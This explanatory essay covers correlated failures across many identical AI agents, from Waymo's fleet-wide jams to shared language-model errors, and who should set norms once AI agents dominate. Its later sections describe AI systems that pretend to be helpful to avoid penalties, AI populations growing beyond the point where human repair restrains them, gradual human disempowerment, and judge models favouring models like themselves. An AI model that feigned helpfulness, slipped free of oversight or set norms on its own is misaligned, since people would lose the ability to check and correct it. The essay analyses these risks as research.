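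The most serious restriction followed a different kind of shared failure. In early November, three Waymo cars drove into the same construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that the state had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May. On November 11 the state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. When one person drives into a closure by mistake, the next driver will probably notice the cones, but when a Waymo car does, the next Waymo car may well do the same.

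### Average safety and shared failure

Waymo's crash record is nevertheless very good. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026) describes an independent study covering about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The blackout hardly affects these figures, because a car stopped at a junction doesn't count as a crash, even if it blocks an ambulance.

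An average also can't show whether failures come one at a time or all together. Suppose each of n agents has a chance f of failing on a given day. The expected number of failures is nf in either case. If the failures are independent, their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is √(nf(1 − f)), which grows with the square root of n. If all the agents fail together or not at all, it is n√(f(1 − f)), which grows in proportion to n. In between, with a correlation r between any two agents, it is

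√(nf(1 − f) · (1 + (n − 1)r)).

The table uses a 1% chance of failure.

| Agents | Expected failures | Spread if independent | Spread if r = 0.01 | Spread if fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 100 | 995 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 9,950 | 99,500 |

A correlation of 0.01 between agents' failures would be almost impossible to notice in a trial with 100 agents, but with a million agents it makes the spread in the number of failures 100 times as large as if the failures were independent.

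Relying on the same formula can leave a company short of staff. When requests for help are independent, a fleet 100 times as large has fluctuations in requests only ten times as large, so it needs fewer spare staff per car. A manager who looked only at ordinary days would cut that spare staffing as the fleet grew, and would be least prepared when a blackout made the cars need help at the same time.

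Running the same software in every car also changes how much evidence a long driving record provides. A million miles driven by a thousand people include many ways of reacting to a flooded street, while the same distance driven by one program may include only one. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, pointed out to Sataua that Waymo's software keeps changing, so part of the record belongs to versions no longer in use. The record is strong evidence about everyday driving but much weaker evidence about rare events that affect a whole fleet. Since everyday crashes injure people every week, the sensible response is to keep the cars in service and fix the failures they share.

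### When a better algorithm gives a worse result

Sharing an algorithm can do harm even under normal conditions. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed this for hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In farming, monoculture means planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. In their model, two firms each hire one applicant, picking in random order. Each firm ranks the applicants using either its own human evaluator or a shared algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than a human evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

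Suppose three applicants are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to either firm. In one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan study, each pair of applicants in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor below 1. With a factor of 0.5 for people and 0.46 for the algorithm, people put the best applicant first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of each firm's hire.

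| Who uses the algorithm | First firm | Second firm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.621 | 0.621 |
| First firm only | 0.638 | 0.614 |
| Both | 0.618 | 0.618 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, but if both use it, both end up slightly worse off than if neither had. This is because the firm that picks second from a shared list has to take the runner-up, even if the list ranked that applicant wrongly, while a separate evaluator might spot a good applicant whom the first firm overlooked. The best applicant gets neither job 12.7% of the time under the shared algorithm and 11.6% of the time with two human evaluators.

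The loss in this example is only about half a percent, and it disappears if the algorithm is much better than people. With a factor of 0.4, for instance, both firms would gain from sharing it. The combined value is highest when only one firm uses the algorithm, so here too a method that helps its only user can stop helping when everyone has it.

### How alike language models are

Buying from different companies doesn't fully solve the problem, because their models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company were more alike, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated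 errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and that models acting as judges favor models similar to themselves. A second model is therefore a weaker check on the first than its accuracy suggests.

Models can give similar answers even to questions that have no wrong answer. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. Companies have since replaced many of these models, so the exact figures are dated. But better models have tended to share more errors, so there is little reason to expect the problem to go away by itself.

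### What developers say about copies

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its model to behave, says that Claude differs from a human professional in, among other things, the scale at which it works and the correlation between its copies. All copies of a model generation have the same weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so their choices are highly correlated and a consistent mistake compounds. The constitution suggests imagining the full range of people who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the response that would be best as a policy for all of them. It also asks Claude to be careful about nudging people toward its own views, because Claude talks to so many people at once.

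The constitution says Claude should prefer cautious options, such as raising a concern or declining to continue, over drastic action of its own, and one reason it gives is that Claude's errors may be duplicated across copies. This is sound advice for a single conversation, but every copy shares the same preference for stopping and asking. Waymo's cars followed a similar policy on December 20, and it failed because they all needed guidance at the same time. A company with a million agents that defer to people when unsure has to plan for an event that makes them all unsure at the same time.

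### Remedies and their costs

A local fallback rule lets an agent act safely when its request gets no answer. After waiting a minute, a car could pull over, or cross as it would at any four-way stop. This needs no extra staff and works even if the telephone network fails. However, the car loses a check that somebody once thought necessary, when the streets are least predictable. Pulling over is safer than crossing, but there may be no free space at the curb.

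More assistants would also remove the queue. In the example, 800 cars need about 73 assistants in a blackout, nearly four times the number busy on an ordinary day. Keeping that many on standby for a rare emergency is expensive, so a company might instead train other staff to help in a surge. This works only if they can start within minutes.

Staggered updates send a new program to a few cars first. This catches ordinary faults before they reach the whole fleet, but it would have missed this one, because 30 cars asking for confirmation are too few to overload 40 assistants. Staggering also delays improvements. At four million miles a week and 1.28 crashes per million miles, a fleet has about five crashes a week. If an update prevents a tenth of those, holding it back from nearly all the cars for four weeks results in about two crashes that it would have prevented.

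Varied policies limit how much can fail at once. If a company splits its fleet evenly among four programs with independent 1% chances of failure, the spread in the number of failed cars falls by half, and the chance that the whole fleet fails drops to one in 100 million. But the chance that at least one program fails rises to 3.9%, so failures become smaller but more frequent. The company must also test four programs, and if three of them drive slightly worse than the best one, more people will be hurt in ordinary crashes to make a rare jam less likely. Variety has fewer drawbacks in choices such as which route to take or where to pull over. It would be dangerous in conventions that others rely on, such as who goes first at a four-way stop.

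These remedies are worth little until they are tested. Matthew Wansley, a law professor, and his coauthor proposed that regulators require companies to take part in simulated emergencies, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). San Francisco also wants these exercises, and wants companies to disclose where their cars stop and for how long. Waymo treats that information as confidential. A useful drill would include the whole fleet, the assistants and the emergency hotline. It could begin with every simulated car in the city requesting help in the same minute, and measure how long the last one waits.

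## Who should set the norms when AI agents are the majority

Testing can show a city which driving rule causes the fewest jams, but not who has the right to choose the rule. A company that works out what is best for its self-driving cars usually just programs them to do it. That decision mostly affects the cars' passengers while the cars are rare, but it largely determines how everyone drives once they make up most of the traffic.

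### A speed limit that people ignore

Suppose all the human drivers on a road exceed the speed limit by the same amount, and each AI car can either keep up with them or obey the limit. Let x be the share of all cars that obey. In this made-up example, the danger per car is

(1 − x) + 3x(1 − x).

The first term is the danger of speeding itself. The second is the danger from overtaking and tailgating, which happen most when half the cars speed. The total danger is 1 if every car speeds and 0 if every car obeys. If all the AI cars obey while people keep speeding, x equals p, and the road becomes safer only when p is above 2/3. The table shows what four answers to how AI cars should behave would mean on this road, and the danger that would result from each.

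| Answer | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to human habits at any share | Keep up, 1 | Keep up, 1 | Keep up, 1 |
| Act as all cars should act | Obey, 1.09 | Obey, 1.25 | Obey, 0.19 |
| Take the best joint action | Keep up, 1 | Keep up, 1 | Obey, 0.19 |
| Change only when people decide | Obey, 1.09 | Obey, 1.25 | Obey, 0.19 |

The last row assumes that people have already decided, by passing a law that sets the limit. Human norms conflict here, since drivers expect something different from what the law requires.

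### Keeping to human habits

An AI car that drives as people do is easy to predict. It doesn't have to measure p or predict what other companies' cars will do, and its maker doesn't gain influence over how others drive by selling more cars. Long-standing habits may also serve purposes nobody has written down.

But at p = 0.95 there are 19 AI cars for every human driver, so the AI cars would be speeding mostly to keep up with one another. The danger would be about five times as great as if they obeyed the speed limit.

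### Acting as everyone should

A company that writes one program for a million cars comes close to deciding what happens when everyone drives the same way, which a single driver can only imagine. Melting Pot's universalization mode tests agents by having every member of the population behave the same way. If an agent follows from the start the rule it would choose for all agents, it never has to change rules as its share grows, and its maker can state the rule openly.

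Rules that would be best if everybody followed them may work badly for someone who follows them before others do, as with the law-abiding cars at p = 0.05. Philosophers call this the problem of partial compliance. It has troubled rule-utilitarians, who judge an act by whether the best set of rules would allow it.

The philosopher Brad Hooker therefore picks the rules that would do the most good if about 90% of people accepted them. *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism* (Hooker and Fletcher, 2008) defends that figure as a compromise, high enough for the rules to be meant for a whole society but low enough that they have to deal with people who reject them. On the example road, the danger is 0.37 when 90% of cars obey, so this test favors obeying, whatever p is.

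Hooker's rules have some flexibility. One is to prevent disasters, which would let a car speed up to avoid being hit from behind. The rules also don't require restraint toward people who refuse to show it in return. That may excuse an AI car from holding back for the sake of speeding drivers, but it doesn't excuse speeding past pedestrians, because they haven't refused to show restraint.

Michael Ridge objected in 2006 that choosing 90% is arbitrary. He proposed judging rules by their average results over every level of acceptance, from nobody to everybody. Obeying the limit then has an average danger of 1, the same as if every car sped. A rule to obey if more than two-thirds of cars do, and otherwise to keep up, has a lower average of 0.85, provided its followers obey whenever they make up more than two-thirds of the cars. Ridge expected the best code to have only a few rough conditions,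 because people have to learn them. A program can store as many as its designers like, so his approach suits AI agents better than it suits people.

An average can mislead, though. Hooker and Fletcher compare a code worth 100 at each of three levels of acceptance with one worth −10, −10 and 323. The second has the higher average, 101, although it is worse at two of the three levels. Similarly, a driving program could have the highest average because it performs superbly at p = 1, yet do worse than its rivals at every share that will occur on the road in the next twenty years.

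Holly Smith, in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules* (2010), found a deeper problem with conditional rules. Even if everyone accepts and follows one, more than one outcome may be possible. Suppose three factories share a river that stays clean unless at least two of them dump waste. A code tells each factory to burn its waste if exactly one other dumps, and to dump if both or neither of the others do. The factories are all following the code if all three dump, which makes the river filthy, but also if one dumps and two burn, which keeps it clean. Similarly, if every car follows the conditional speed rule, they may all obey the limit, with a danger of 0, or all speed, with a danger of 1.

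Smith considered judging each code at the level of acceptance where it does the most good, since those who teach a code can influence how many people accept it. She concluded that this version fails too, partly because a code's results depend on what the people who reject it do instead. On the example road at p = 0.5, obeying produces a danger of 1.25 if the human drivers keep speeding, but 0.81 if half of them also slow down. A city can measure how drivers respond only at today's AI share, so it has to guess how they will respond at a higher one.

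### The best joint action

In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Regan (1980) looked for a theory that is adaptable, meaning that its followers, "whoever and however numerous they may be", always produce the best results they can as a group, given what everyone else does. The blog post *Co-operative Utilitarianism* (2010) gives this definition and recounts Regan's proof that no theory can be adaptable if it only tells each person which outward act to choose. Regan's own theory tells each person to find out who else is willing to cooperate and then do their part in the best plan for that group.

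The example road shows why good individual judgment isn't enough. One more obedient car makes the road safer only if more than a third of cars already obey. Suppose p is 0.95 and all the AI cars are speeding. Each can correctly judge that slowing down alone would add danger, so they all keep speeding and the danger stays at 1 instead of falling to 0.19. At p = 0.5, they can instead get stuck obeying, because a car that sped up alone would add danger, even though the danger would fall from 1.25 to 1 if they all sped up together. Agents that look for the best joint plan avoid both outcomes. They also avoid the ambiguity that Smith found, because they have to pick the better of the two patterns.

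Agents need to know who is cooperating. In a LessWrong discussion of *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, its author stressed that agents have to follow the theory, not merely happen to act as it recommends. This may be easier for software than for people, since copies of one program can recognize one another and know how the others will decide.

Of the four answers, this one gives the lowest danger at every share in the table. But it takes human behavior as given and leaves open what counts as best, and for whom. Pricing programs that keep prices high are also very good at joint action, but they act for sellers. On the example road at p = 0.5, the best joint action is for half the cars to break the law together. Once p passes 2/3, they would all slow down, and the remaining drivers would have to accept a change nobody had consulted them about. That change is supported by the law, but a change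 in another case might not be.

### Waiting for people to decide

If people decide when a norm changes, those affected can have a say, including residents who never get into a car. They can ask for reasons and reverse the decision. A public decision can also set a date that everyone believes, as Sweden's did when the country switched to driving on the right.

In the example, waiting for a decision makes the road 9% more dangerous at p = 0.05 and 25% more dangerous at p = 0.5 than it would be if the cars kept up with traffic. A legislature could avoid that added danger by deciding in advance to let AI cars keep up with traffic until they make up two-thirds of the cars, and to require them to obey after that. Engineers would estimate the two-thirds threshold, and legislators would decide whether to minimize only danger to road users or to count noise and journey times too.

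A small change to the road may be better than either of the cars' two options. If the law kept AI cars in the slow lane, and this cut the 3 in the formula to 1, obeying would make the road safer whatever the AI cars' share of traffic. People who argue about whether agents should follow a bad habit or break with it sometimes overlook this kind of change.

Legislatures are slow, however, and if they do nothing, the old rule stays even if no one still wants it. The fourth answer, "people decide," is also too vague. When the managers of a car company approve a new program, people have decided. The fourth answer differs from the others only if it names a body that is accountable to everyone affected.

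### When the human norm is a bad one

Some human norms are unsafe or unjust. Landlords in many places once turned tenants away because of their race, and an agent that copied them would have done the same. An agent that waits for a new law can end up taking part in a wrong for years.

Hooker and Fletcher distinguish rules that hold whatever other people do, such as the rule against killing innocent people, from rules that may lapse when too few people follow them. An agent can refuse to take part in a serious wrong at either p = 0.05 or p = 0.95, because refusing doesn't require anyone else to adopt a new convention. Choosing the convention that everybody must live by is a bigger step, and the agent's own confidence that the new convention is better isn't enough to justify it.

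A large AI share does not give agents the authority to set norms either. The share is a proportion of cars, trades or messages, not of people entitled to vote. If 95% of cars were AI-driven (p = 0.95), one company might own all of them, and some would be empty. Passengers, other drivers, pedestrians and people who live along the road all have a claim to decide. If most of them prefer what the AI cars do, they can say so at an election. Agents can also shift a convention without anyone having chosen the change, as they did in the groups that described a tangram.

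Even if AI systems came to have interests of their own that deserve weight, giving each agent one vote would be a poor way to count those interests. An operator can start another million copies of an agent overnight, so whoever had the most computers would control the vote.

### How limited human help could run out

A right to decide the norms is worth little if AI systems and the companies behind them can ignore the decision. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models when competition among AI systems would favor those that help people.

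In this model, AI systems come in families of copies that share the same weights and infrastructure. In every training cycle, each copy either uses a fraction c of its resources to serve people or uses everything to multiply. In normal cycles, the helpful copies multiply more slowly. But with probability q, a failure hits the whole family, and copies continue only if someone restores them. If people restore only the copies that helped, and the family can't repair itself, a family with no helpful copies dies out at the first failure.

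Helping people is therefore a kind of insurance. Growth compounds over many cycles, so avoiding one disastrous loss can be worth a small sacrifice in every normal cycle. With q = 0.05 and c = 0.1, the family that grows fastest in the long run has half of its copies helping. The copies don't have to care about people or plan ahead for this to happen, because families with other proportions grow more slowly.

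The insurance is worth less to a family that can repair itself. If people always restore the right copies, the helpful share that competition favors is

q/c − (1 − q)a,

or zero if that is negative. Here a is a copy's own capacity for repair divided by the help that people can give it. If the total amount of human help is fixed, doubling the AI population halves the help available to each copy, so a doubles. The table applies the formula with the same q and c, starting from a = 0.1.

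| Size of AI population | Own repair relative to human help | Helpful share favored |
|---|---|---|
| Starting size | 0.1 | 41% |
| 2 times | 0.2 | 31% |
| 4 times | 0.4 | 12% |
| 6 times | 0.6 | 0% |

In this table, growth alone removes AI agents' reason to be helpful, as the technology hasn't improved and people are just as careful about whom they help. Lo and Zhao show that this loss becomes permanent if AI families can keep growing without human repairs. If they can't, shared failures keep cutting the population back, and helping people can become worthwhile again.

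People can also weaken the incentive by restoring the wrong copies. With these numbers and no self-repair, competition favors giving no help at all unless people restore at least 74% of the helpful copies and no more than 26% of the others. Checking which copies were helpful takes effort, but everyone shares the benefit, so people are tempted to leave it to someone else.

Strict control doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, people restrict the growth of any system they judge to be unhelpful, but they misjudge a tenth of the systems. Cutting growth by about 12% to 56% favors systems that really help. A harsher penalty favors systems that spend resources to look helpful, because people still penalize honest ones by mistake. The helpful behavior that the restrictions produced can fade when they end, unless people still reward it.

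Even if competition favors some help, it may be too little for people to thrive. Lo and Zhao sampled 400,000 combinations of assumptions and found enough help in 2.4% of them. When people also rewarded helpful systems in normal times, with a bonus equal to 20% of a copy's usual growth, the share rose to 36.4%. These percentages depend on the ranges Lo and Zhao chose and aren't probabilities of what will happen.

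The model rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that copies that don't help people harm them, and that this harm grows as AI systems become more numerous relative to people. In most of the analysis, AI behavior adjusts immediately to whatever competition favors, though in Lo and Zhao's own simulations the adjustment took 12 to 45 human generations. Copies choose independently, whereas a family of copies acting as a single agent would either help fully or not at all. The model also largely leaves out governments and companies, and its AI systems don't plan.

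Lo and Zhao also measure the AI population in computing power, so their results don't convert into a value of p for a road or a market. Their model gives good reason to set up ways to check AI systems and reward the helpful ones while those systems still need people, but it doesn't predict that people will lose influence or give a date for it.

### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because they depend on people. About 60% of American national income has long gone to workers, who spend it on what they want. People also vote and choose what to buy, but those powers are easier to keep when economies and governments need their work.

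If AI systems do most of that work, the dependence weakens even if no AI system seizes power. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. Companies that keep people in charge of every decision may lose to competitors that don't. Those competitors can then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the trend harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this could permanently deprive humanity of influence, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

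On this view, people could keep the formal right to set the speed limit but lose the practical ability to change it. This could happen if no city official understood the traffic any longer, or if the city depended on the fleet for its ambulances. Lo and Zhao include a small version of this gradual loss in an appendix, where people keep fewer skills that work without AI as AI failures become rarer.

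Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as a force that pushes society along while people hardly react. In their account, each change reinforces the next, but Jedlička expects people to notice what is happening and organize against it, which could slow the trend, reverse it or split the world into countries that take different paths. The expectation of powerful AI could itself cause upheaval before the technology arrives.

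California's decision to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways gives Jedlička some support. But Waymo is one company and its cars are still a small part of traffic, so the state could act without much disruption. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a later stage, when stopping the machines would be far more disruptive. Resistance would make the outcome they fear less certain, but Jedlička's alternative is also worrying because it includes major social conflict.

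### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, the leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about handing decisions to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think people will and often should hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills cited unnamed sources and past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

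Supporters of handing more decisions to AI argue that once self-driving cars are clearly safer, it makes sense for people to drive much less, and that the same reasoning applies to other decisions AI makes better. But Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

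Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished AI that governs people from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. A second Axios report, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), quotes his charge that rivals "repeat slogans" about human control without changing their products. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post didn't address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its reporting.

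Both sides say that people should govern, so they are closer than the headlines suggested. It is harder to say where a task ends and governing begins, and the answer depends partly on the AI share. One car that picks its own speed is completing a task. If one company's program drives 95% of the cars, it in practice sets the speed of the road, and the people in the other 5% have to adjust. A legislature could require a company to get public approval before changing such a rule once its program drives more than a set share of the cars.
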